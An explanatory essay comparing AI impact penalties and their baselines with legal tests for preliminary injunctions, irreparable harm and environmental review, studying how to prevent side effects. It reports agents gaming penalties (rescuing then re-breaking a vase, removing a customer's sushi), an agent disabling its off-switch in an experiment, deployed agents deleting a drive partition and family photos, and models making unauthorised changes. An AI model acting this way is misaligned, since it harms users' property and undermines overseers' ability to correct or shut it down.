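# Baselines and irreversibility in AI impact penalties, tested against the law of irreparable harm

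## What is an impact penalty, and why compare it with the law?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world from a chosen baseline. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes nobody asked for that the agent causes while pursuing its goal. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

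Courts and environmental regulators have handled a similar problem for much longer. A judge may have to decide whether to stop a demolition before anyone knows who owns the house. An agency may have to examine the likely effects of a dam before approving it. Both must choose a state of the world to compare against, work out which changes nobody could reverse, and decide how much those changes matter. The designer of an impact penalty faces the same three tasks, but must also express the answers as numbers.

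### The side-effects problem

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, gives two small examples that show what a penalty has to achieve. In the first, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, but the shortest path runs through a vase, which will break if the agent goes that way. In the second, an agent must make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. By default, both agents will do something irreversible. The designer wants to prevent the first breakage and permit the second, because the first agent can walk round the vase and arrive only slightly later, while the second has no other way to do its job.

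A reward for reaching point B doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks. A designer could add a penalty for each object the agent must not damage. Krakovna and colleagues accept that this can work for an agent in a narrow setting, but it takes a lot of human effort and is unlikely to scale to more varied environments. They want a general rule that protects the vase without the designer having to list it.

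Agents in commercial use now cause side effects of this sort. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. While clearing the cache of a single project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. A user who asked another agent, Claude Cowork, to clean up a desktop lost a folder of about 15 years of family photographs. The incidents come from two public repositories, so they are evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often. Wang and colleagues also trace much of the damage to how much an agent does between points of human involvement, so a better reward is only one possible remedy.

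### The formula

The agent is the system that chooses what to do, and its environment is everything it acts on. Time is divided into steps, and the state is the situation at one step, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is what the agent does in that step, and the reward is the number it receives for taking that action in that state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The no-op is an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

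With an impact penalty, the agent receives this total at each step *t*:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $a_t$ is the action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The first term, $r$, is the ordinary task reward. The baseline, $s'_{t+1}$, is the actual or hypothetical state of the world used for comparison. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between $s_{t+1}$ and $s'_{t+1}$ as a number. The weight $\beta$ (beta) sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of deviation.

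The weight $\beta$ can be set so that the agent spares the vase but still breaks eggs for an omelette. Suppose that the shortcut through the vase is worth 2 points more than the detour, that an omelette is worth 50, and that a broken vase and a bowl of broken eggs each count as one unit of deviation, penalized once. If $\beta$ is 10, breaking either one carries a penalty of 10. The agent walks around the vase, because the shortcut gains only 2 points, but it breaks the eggs, because the omelette gains 50. Any weight between 2 and 50 gives the same result. Below 2, the agent breaks the vase too, and above 50 it doesn't make the omelette.

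A flat prohibition could not do this. Much of the earlier work on safe learning used constraints, such as a rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, that rule forbids making the omelette, however high the reward.

But the agent breaks the eggs and spares the vase only because of the sizes of the rewards. Nothing in the formula marks the eggs as intended and the vase as unintended. If a delivery were urgent enough for the shortcut to be worth 60 points, the agent with a weight of 10 would break the vase too, whether or not its owner agreed. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which Krakovna and colleagues chose by trial. For each penalty in each of their small simulated worlds, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a separate performance function, which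 represented the designer's true preferences and which the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a laboratory, but it helps little elsewhere, because a designer who could write such a function for a real kitchen could use it as the reward and drop the penalty.

A designer also chooses the baseline and the deviation measure, and can choose each separately. Researchers have tried three baselines: the world as it was when the agent was deployed, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual practice as penalising departures from a scenario in which the agent takes no action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the third baseline so that the agent is penalised only once for each action and not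 at all for doing nothing.

The deviation measure is hard to define because every action moves an enormous number of atoms. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, recounts a thought experiment about an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would add almost nothing to the AI's total. A usable measure therefore has to track changes that people care about. This weakens one attraction of impact penalties, the hope that "change little" would be much easier to specify than the full range of human values.

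Naiff and Goel add prediction as a third difficulty. An agent must predict the effects of its action, but even lifting a finger can change the distant future through chaotic systems such as the weather. They argue that a penalty should cover only effects the agent could predict to some extent.

### Two legal procedures

A preliminary injunction is a court order that restrains or requires conduct while a case is undecided. For Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, the critical fact is that the court uses its power to coerce before it has found anyone liable. The main justification is that one side may exploit the delay. A defendant could sell the pet whose ownership is in dispute, or send a contested Vermeer abroad, and the judge's ruling would come too late to matter. An earlier article, *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (Bray, 2025), describes the injunction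 as a "hold in place" order.

US federal courts decide whether to grant one by a test with four factors, which the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff, the party asking for the order, must show:

- likely success on the merits, the question of which party is right in law
- likely irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a final judgment could not adequately remedy
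- a balance of hardships (the Court's word is "equities") that favours the plaintiff
- that the order would serve the public interest

On the second factor, the law firm Hunton explains that a court doesn't need to step in early if money could fully compensate the plaintiff. The third factor compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order with the harm the defendant would suffer under it.

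In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in anti-submarine training off southern California, arguing that the sound injures whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts imposed restrictions and held that a possibility of irreparable harm is enough when the plaintiff's legal case is strong. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient and required the harm to be likely. But the stricter standard did not decide the case, because the Court held that even if the plaintiffs had proved irreparable harm, the need for trained crews plainly outweighed it.

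Bray argues that when the aim is to keep the court's options open, judges should weigh the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court does nothing against the hardship to the defendant if it acts. The merits should matter only because they affect how probable the various irreparable harms are. In practice, Bray finds, courts are moving towards a test with one factor, the merits, so anyone who borrows the four-part version is borrowing a neater test than the one courts now apply.

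Environmental review takes place before an agency approves a project. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a US federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement for any major action that would significantly affect the human environment. If a shorter study, called an environmental assessment, finds no significant impact, the agency can skip the full statement. Under the Act's current text, a statement must cover, among other things, foreseeable effects, a reasonable range of alternatives, the negative effects of taking no action, and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. The agency must also publish the statement with the comments it receives, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a US government sourcebook.

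NEPA imposes only procedural duties, as the Court noted in *Winter*. An agency must take a hard look at a project's consequences, but it may then go ahead even if the project is harmful. An impact penalty, by contrast, directly affects which action the AI chooses.

Congress may soon change how these reviews run. The Senate passed a broad permitting bill in November 2026, but it still needed to become law (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). Before the vote, Jones (2026) noted in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* that the bill would tighten review timelines and that critics feared less scrutiny of environmental harm.

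### Three questions in common

Laid next to each other, the penalty and the two procedures line up like this:

| Question | Impact penalty | Preliminary injunction | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | The baseline, often a world in which the agent does nothing | The status quo, the state of affairs a court tries to preserve until it decides | The alternatives, including no action |
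| Can anyone undo it? | The deviation measure, in many proposals | Irreparable harm | Irreversible and irretrievable commitments |
| Worth how much? | The weight β, and any values built into the deviation measure | The balance of hardships and the public interest | No fixed weight: the agency decides after the study |

The legal test and the impact penalty don't match in every respect. Irreparable harm depends on what a court can remedy, which differs from what is physically reversible. The penalty formula also has no counterpart to likely success on the merits, where a court asks whether the defendant was probably entitled to act. The penalty for breaking an egg is the same whether the kitchen's owner ordered an omelette or forbade one. Only the task reward can account for permission.

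The law is a useful comparison because its definitions have been tested in disputes, where lawyers on each side look for the reading of a rule that suits their client and courts have to respond. In *Winter*, the two sides and the appeals court measured the effects of the same Navy sonar exercises in different ways. The Navy stressed that it had trained with sonar in the same waters for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal. The plaintiffs answered that some injuries would go unseen, because beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface. The appeals court used the Navy's own forecasts to count 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances of behaviour.

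Training tests a penalty much as litigants test a legal definition, though without any intent to cheat. It favours whichever policy earns the most after the deduction, including one that keeps the deduction low in a way that defeats the penalty's purpose. In one simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents earned their reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the penalty measured change from a baseline in which the vase broke. Litigants have contested the legal definition of irreparable harm for generations, while impact penalties have been tested in a few simulated environments, so the law is at least a good source of test cases.

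Legal scholars disagree about these definitions too, so the law doesn't supply ready answers. Bray remarks in passing that there are multiple baselines for assessing harm. A judge can also narrow or lift a preliminary injunction as the facts come in, whereas a designer has to fix the formula before the agent encounters the case.

No published work appears to test impact penalties against these legal definitions point by point, though several come near. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that uses law to guide AI systems. It describes three routes, and the comparison here follows the one that treats legal concepts as a structural blueprint for problems of reliability and trust. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further and calls law and AI alignment "isomorphic", so that methods from one may well apply to the other. But impact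 penalties have no counterpart to the merits, which is a reason to doubt so close a match, at least for impact penalties.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) develops a formal definition of harm, because autonomous systems have no informal understanding of it to guide them. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft seems intuitively to have harmed a group of refugees, although both of its possible actions would have led to their deaths. If the measure counts only deaths and the baseline is the other action, the deviation is zero.

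Most of the parallels between penalties and legal rules are therefore new arguments. Those without a named author rest on the reasoning given here, not on an established literature.

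## What should an AI system's effects be measured against?

An agent's effect on the world is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would otherwise be. The three baselines researchers have tried define "otherwise" differently, and the same behaviour can receive a very different penalty under each.

### Three baselines on one timeline

Suppose someone switches on a kitchen robot beside a burning candle. The robot moves a chair in step 1, does nothing in step 2, and knocks a cup off the table in step 3. The candle is 10 cm tall at the start and loses 1 cm per step whatever the robot does.

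| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world, $s_t$ | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 9 cm, chair moved, cup whole | 8 cm, chair moved, cup whole | 7 cm, chair moved, cup broken |
| Starting-state baseline, $s_0$ | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole |
| Inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$ | 10 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 9 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 8 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 7 cm, chair in place, cup whole |
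| Stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | (no action yet) | 9 cm, chair in place, cup whole | 8 cm, chair moved, cup whole | 7 cm, chair moved, cup whole |

The notation comes from Krakovna and colleagues. The subscript gives the time of the state. The number in brackets gives the moment at which the hypothetical world branches off from the real one, after which the agent takes only no-ops. If $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ when the agent takes one no-op, the three baselines are:

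$$\begin{aligned}
\text{starting state:} \quad & s'_t = s_0 \\
\text{inaction:} \quad & s'_t = s_t^{(0)} = I^t(s_0) \\
\text{stepwise inaction:} \quad & s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)} = I(s_{t-1})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $I^t$ means applying $I$ to the starting state $t$ times in a row.

At step 3, the starting-state baseline differs from the actual world in the candle, the chair and the cup. The inaction baseline differs in the chair and the cup, and the stepwise inaction baseline differs only in the cup. The moved chair adds to the robot's penalty at all three steps under the inaction baseline, but only at step 1 under the stepwise one.

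The starting-state baseline comes from research on safe exploration, in which an agent learns to return to where it began. It works well when only the agent changes the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that when other things change it too, this baseline can penalise an agent for the moving hands of a clock.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the original inaction baseline, the world in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. To make this a definite event, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's task is to keep the world given that the signal arrives close to the world given that it is blocked. The chance of blocking must be above zero because a probability conditional on an impossible event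 has no standard definition. They would also seal the AI in a box, so that people can't tell whether it is running and don't change their behaviour because of it.

Most later work uses a simpler version, in which the agent is present but takes only no-ops. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the two versions differ because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. For example, a motionless robot can block a doorway.

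Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline partly because the inaction baseline can lead an agent to rescue a vase and then let it break, as in the conveyor-belt simulation. They connect each baseline with an assumption about what makes the world worth preserving. A designer who chooses the starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged at deployment. Choosing the inaction baseline means trusting the processes already under way at that point, and choosing the stepwise baseline means allowing for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does. If someone sits in a chair that the robot moved, the stepwise baseline at the next step includes that person in that chair. In the inaction baseline, the person is still sitting somewhere else, and the gap between this baseline and the actual world grows as more people respond to the robot.

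### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of every action in every state and updates it after each move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, or complete runs. The share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000, and in the last 1,000 the agent always chose the action with the highest estimate. The researchers averaged their results over 20 repeats with different random numbers. They tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ in a grid search, using the scores from the last 100 episodes. They then scaled the scores so that 1 stood for the best behaviour and 0 for the behaviour they wanted to prevent. The agents also had a perfect model of what would follow a no-op, which no robot has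 outside a simulation.

The team combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the present state to the baseline. Relative reachability measures how much harder other states are to reach from the present state than from the baseline. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed.

The Sushi environment is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square after every action. A dish of sushi is on the belt, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. One route leaves the sushi alone and another knocks the dish off the belt, and both take the same number of steps. Knocking the dish off is interference, meaning that the agent avoids a penalty by stopping a change that somebody else would have brought about.

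An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the customer's food and scored 0, so a penalty meant to prevent damage made them behave worse than no penalty at all. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, every measure produced near-optimal scores.

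The agents took the food because the dish is intact in the starting state. Many states that contain sushi are reachable from there, but they become unreachable once the customer eats it. An agent that removes the dish keeps some of those states reachable and so reduces its penalty. In the other two baselines the customer eats the sushi anyway, so saving it doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

Unreachability avoided this failure only because the agent in this world cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so the measure stays at its maximum of 1 on both routes. Subtracting the same amount from both totals doesn't change which is larger. This hardly counts in the measure's favour, because a penalty already at its maximum also gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

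Interference was unusually easy to provoke in this test because the two routes were equally good for the task. Even a tiny penalty could decide between them, and no choice of $\beta$ would have fixed that. But interference also appeared when it took the agent longer. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used a version in which the agent had to take a longer path to reach the sushi. Their agent received a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks. It interfered once per episode on average without a baseline, and never with a no-op baseline. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a different world, where a pallet was moving towards a person. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with the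 starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

The 2020 paper also gives interference an exact definition. Remove the task reward, so that the agent earns only the bonus (or pays only the penalty). Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ then earns from the starting state, with later amounts discounted, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as taking no-ops throughout. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy satisfies

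$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task has no good reason to depart from the default. If it still scores higher by departing, the bonus is rewarding interference.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states. Applied to the restaurant, the sushi is uneaten in $x_0$ and eaten in $x_1$. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and cannot return, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that a later task will require each state. If the bonus has no baseline, holding the world still pays whenever

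$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

where $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of its value today. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless a later task is at least 100 times as likely to require eaten sushi as uneaten sushi. From $x_0$ it can still reach $x_1$ one step later, at a cost of only 1%, whereas from $x_1$ it can never go back. Krakovna and colleagues prove that adding a baseline removes this incentive in any deterministic environment, meaning one without chance.

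Preventing change can do harm even when nobody goes hungry. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* models the world without an agent using a separate set of probabilities, under which people keep improving things for themselves. In its worked example, on a 48 by 48 grid, the future without an agent is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would therefore destroy almost half the value. The parameters were chosen only to make the example concrete, so the exact share means little, but the example shows why the starting state is a poor stand-in for a world without the agent.

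### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise inaction baseline has its own weakness, which is that it can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline the agent is still holding it, so the vase is intact in both cases. By the time it hits the ground, the agent's last action is something else, perhaps a harmless step to the left. The vase would have broken without that step too, so the breakage is now part of the baseline and the agent is never penalized for it.

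Researchers use inaction rollouts to account for delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent drops it. A rollout starts from a given state and predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The designer runs one rollout from the present state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the present state, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

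Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, using a weighted average:

$$\text{rollout value} = (1-\gamma)\,\big(v_0 + \gamma v_1 + \gamma^2 v_2 + \dots\big)$$

Here $v_0$ is the value of the rollout's starting state on one of the deviation measure's scales, and $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on are the values of the states that follow. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a state is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, the vase breaks two steps from now, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The rollout from the baseline is then worth 1, and the one from the present state about 0.02. The agent is penalized for a loss of 0.98, whereas comparing the two present states directly would have shown no loss.

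Rollouts changed the agent's behavior in Turner and colleagues' off-switch experiment. The agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch. Suppose that the penalty depends only on how long the agent can stay on, at one point per step. If the comparison covers a single no-op, the agent still has time to disable the switch at the next step. It appears to lose only one point by waiting, so the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1. In a rollout, the agent keeps waiting until it is shut down, and the penalty rises to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the experiment's setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. In the experiment, the agent with rollouts left the switch alone, while the agent without them disabled it at every penalty weight that still allowed it to finish its task.

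Rollouts oddly assume that the agent takes one more action and then stops for good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the rollout includes the take-off but the agent cannot prepare for the landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. Naiff and Goel consider having the agent choose a plan for several steps and comparing the whole plan with inaction over the same period. This allows for the landing, but within that period it works like the full inaction baseline, including the incentive to offset. It also misses effects that arrive after the period ends.

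A rollout also penalizes a delayed effect only once, when the agent sets it in motion. From then on, the coming damage is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers run the baseline from the start of the episode instead of using the stepwise version, which had performed well in their earlier experiments.

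### One alternative world or many?

All these comparisons depend on prediction, and chance makes it unclear what the designer should compare. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The AI's impact is enormous compared with the single world in which it was off. Armstrong and Levinstein think it should count as low, because many trivial things could have swung such a close vote. They would instead compare the probability of each outcome with the AI on and with it off. Lindner and colleagues favour the same approach, since in a chaotic world a comparison with one specific alternative would penalise almost every action, and the agent might do nothing.

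The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to break the vase, and should not break it itself the other nine times. An average over all the possibilities does not distinguish these cases. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the agent's world with one specific alternative in which every chance event turns out the same way as in the agent's world. In a simulator, this can be done by reusing the random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere.

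The two examples should be treated differently because the voter's choice was an unpredictable result of the agent's action, while the person's clumsiness was unrelated to the agent. To handle both, a baseline would have to separate chance events the agent influences from those it doesn't, which requires a causal model of the world as well as a forecast.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues noticed a more basic flaw in the stepwise baseline. Suppose the agent is driving along a winding road and spills coffee in the car. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that moment, and without steering the car would soon have crashed. The penalty therefore compares a car with coffee on its seats to a wrecked car. If the deviation measure counts only losses, the agent isn't penalized for the spill, because the crash would have spilled the coffee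 too. By the same reasoning, the agent could scrape the door or bruise a passenger without penalty.

Rollouts don't help, since the car stops steering and crashes in both. Counting every difference from the baseline, instead of only the losses, doesn't help either. Staying on the road then counts as a large deviation from the wreck, and spilling the coffee could even reduce the penalty by making the car slightly more like the wreck.

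Starting the comparison earlier sometimes works. If the agent began with a parked car, the inaction baseline is a parked car with the coffee unspilled, so the spill counts as an effect. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent then did nothing, the car would crash at the first bend. The baseline therefore contains a wreck from that point on, and lesser damage goes unpenalized for the rest of the journey. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that designers must solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

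The original proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein copes better with this case. If nobody had ever switched the AI on, a person would probably have gone on driving, whereas a no-op leaves the car without a driver. The two baselines give similar results for a robot crossing a room, but they differ when people have given the agent a job that someone must keep doing. However, the designer has to estimate what people would have done without the AI, which becomes guesswork once they have relied on it for years.

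Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues reply, in effect, that it should represent whatever happens by default, good or bad. In their view, its purpose is to filter out outcomes the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Krakovna takes the same view in a LessWrong post written under the user name Vika, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020). When a reader asked about people who die because the agent does nothing, Krakovna answered that the agent is not responsible for a death in a world where nobody deployed it.

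That answer is reasonable for an agent that nobody depends on. It fails on the winding road, because an agent that takes the wheel and then lets go causes the crash. A no-op is a neutral baseline only if neither the agent's earlier actions nor its owner's decision to rely on it has made inaction dangerous.

### Choosing a default in advance

One remedy is to replace the no-op with a more sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but add that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent's actions with it. An expert could also write a safe policy by hand, although Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

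A proposal from the insurance field would put the default into a contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that charges an agent a toll before each action with outside consequences. One of the contract's two points of comparison, a "contractually identified no-op", helps to determine which actions need a price. An action needs one only if, compared with the no-op, it changes the probabilities of something on the contract's list, such as a financial ledger or a message to a third party. The agent must also be unable to reverse the change on its own, freely and at once, within limits that the contract sets.

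The price itself depends on a different comparison, with a "minimal-authority safe default". This is the least committing action that still serves the same intention. For sending an email it is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is recording the proposed change without making it. The toll for an action $a$ with safe default $a^0$ is

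$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\big(L^{\mathrm{do}(a),\,\pi^+}\big) - \rho_t\big(L^{\mathrm{do}(a^0),\,\pi^+}\big)$$

where $L$ is the eventual loss, $\pi^+$ is the policy that the agent follows afterwards, and $\rho_t$ (rho) turns an uncertain loss into a single figure for risk. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. Because the agent carries on working in both branches, this comparison avoids the problem of the jump without a landing.

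The choice of default can change the toll substantially. Suppose the risk figure is 30 dollars for sending an email and 2 dollars for the default, saving a draft. The toll is the difference, 28 dollars. An operator who could name a different default, with a risk figure of 25 dollars, would pay only 5. Chen therefore requires the contract to fix the default for each action in advance, so that the operator can't choose it after seeing the toll.

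Chen's examples come from office work and finance, where a cheap and harmless substitute is usually available. A contract for driving might name slowing down and pulling over as substitutes, but someone would have to check that they are safe on every bend. Chen acknowledges that some situations offer no substitute with a lower risk and that the agent may then refuse to act, which in a moving car is the original problem. The paper's main guarantee is that, if the cost estimates are valid, the agent's total tolls will, with high probability, stay within its budget. Chen doesn't claim that the tolls improve outcomes.

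Another approach compares the agent's actions with what the user allowed, rather than with a hypothetical world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task lists the permitted changes, and the benchmark counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. In one task, a customer has written about an outage, and the user asks the agent to reply. An agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket exceeds its permission. A baseline in which the agent did nothing would make both the reply and the comment deviations, whereas SABench counts only the comment.

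Of 2,211 runs with 11 language models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% did. Rates by model ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The worst results came from ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything but failed to 38.8% of the time. These models are older than today's strongest systems, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

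A list of permissions can tell requested changes from unrequested ones, which the penalty formula can't do. It would also catch the spilled coffee, since nobody gave permission for that. But SABench only records what the agent does, so an agent that let a car crash by doing nothing would break no rule. The benchmark also doesn't measure how severe an unauthorised change is. *Task Success Is Not Enough* calls its lists an explicit default that others can audit, and accepts that they aren't the correct boundary for everyone. Someone also has to write a list for each kind of task, which is much of the work a general impact penalty was supposed to save.

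## How do courts decide which state of affairs to preserve?

A judge who orders the parties to preserve a state of affairs has to pick a date, because the situation may have changed several times since the dispute began. The day the lawsuit was filed would most closely match the starting-state baseline, but American courts usually look further back, to the last arrangement both sides accepted before the dispute.

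### The last uncontested status quo

US federal cases usually begin in district courts. Appeals go to one of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a region called a circuit. A few cases then reach the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court said in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that the limited purpose of a preliminary injunction is to preserve the parties' relative positions until trial, and it repeated this in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Lower courts call those positions the status quo and generally define it, in the words of a standard treatise, as the "last peaceable uncontested status existing between the parties before the dispute developed".

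Suppose a man has long shared a path with his neighbour. He fences it off on Monday, and the neighbour sues on Tuesday. The path is closed when the lawsuit begins, but it was open when last uncontested, so an order to take down the fence restores the status quo. If courts preserved whatever existed on the day of the lawsuit, anyone could improve their position by acting before the other side reached a judge.

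Thirteen judges argued over the rule in the Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a case about whether a religious group could go on drinking a tea that contains an illegal drug. The court already asked for a stronger case from plaintiffs who wanted any of three kinds of injunction:

- one that changes the status quo
- one that compels the other side to act
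- one that gives the plaintiff substantially everything a trial could

The judges voted seven to six to keep the extra burden for orders that change the status quo. A plaintiff seeking such an order must make a strong showing on both the merits and the balance of harms. At the time, a plaintiff could sometimes get an ordinary injunction by raising serious questions about the merits.

A mandatory injunction orders a party to act, and a prohibitory injunction orders it to refrain. Mandatory injunctions usually change the status quo, and many courts treat "mandatory" and "changing the status quo" as the same thing. Judge Murphy, who wrote for the seven on this point, distinguished them. Some situations last only because someone keeps working at them. An older case that Murphy cited calls this a "condition of action", as opposed to a "condition of rest". If a company has supplied a hospital with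 electricity for years, an order to keep supplying it requires action but preserves the status quo. Courts still have reason to be wary of such an order because a judge may have to supervise the company's work.

This distinction shows why a no-op baseline fails on a winding road. A moving car is in a condition of action, so an agent that lets go of the wheel upsets the status quo, even though it has "done nothing".

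The line between acting and refraining is also easy to blur. "Keep the power on" and "don't cut the power" are the same order. In the tea case, the judges disagreed about how to classify a single injunction of 11 pages and 36 paragraphs. Judge Seymour, who wrote for the six, called it prohibitory because its overall effect was to stop the government from enforcing drug laws against the group. Murphy pointed to paragraphs that required officials to meet inspection deadlines, appoint a contact person and negotiate over the disposal of tea. A designer who builds a penalty around the no-op relies on the same line, and has to draw it before knowing which cases will be hard to classify.

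Judge McConnell, who joined the seven, gave the fullest defence of the status quo. People feel the loss of something they have more sharply than the lack of something they hoped for. In a study McConnell cited, duck hunters would pay an average of $247 for the privilege of keeping a wetland undeveloped, but would want $1,044 to give up that privilege if they already had it. Change also disrupts people, and a change ordered by mistake disrupts them again when it is reversed. Both sides may also be tempted to act tactically. A defendant who expects to lose a piece of land may strip it first, and a plaintiff may want an injunction mainly to put pressure on the defendant. The last arrangement both sides accepted predates these temptations.

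### A lake or a river

The choice of date mattered a great deal in a dispute over a Florida lake, which Judge Thornberry (1974) reviewed for the Fifth Circuit in *Canal Authority of the State of Florida v. Callaway*. In 1968, engineers finished a dam on the Ocklawaha River as part of a planned barge canal. It flooded about 13,000 acres and left about 1,135 acres of large hardwood trees standing in the new lake, where they began to die.

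President Nixon halted the canal in January 1971, and the US Forest Service recommended draining the lake to save as many trees as possible. The canal's supporters sued to keep the water in. In September 1971, a district judge barred the government from lowering the lake below 18 feet above sea level. A task force of more than 50 experts then recommended 13 feet. The judge allowed the lower level for part of 1972 but refused in January 1973 to let it continue, although scientists predicted that up to 120,000 trees would die without it.

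The district judge reasoned that the lake had acquired its own wildlife and recreation, and so had become a status quo that would normally deserve temporary protection. The status quo was a lake used for fishing and boating if measured from 1971, but a river lined with swamp forest if measured from before the dam. Using the last uncontested date doesn't clearly settle which one to preserve. Environmental groups first sued over the canal in September 1969, when the lake already existed, so the river counts as the status quo only if the dispute began well before the lawsuit.

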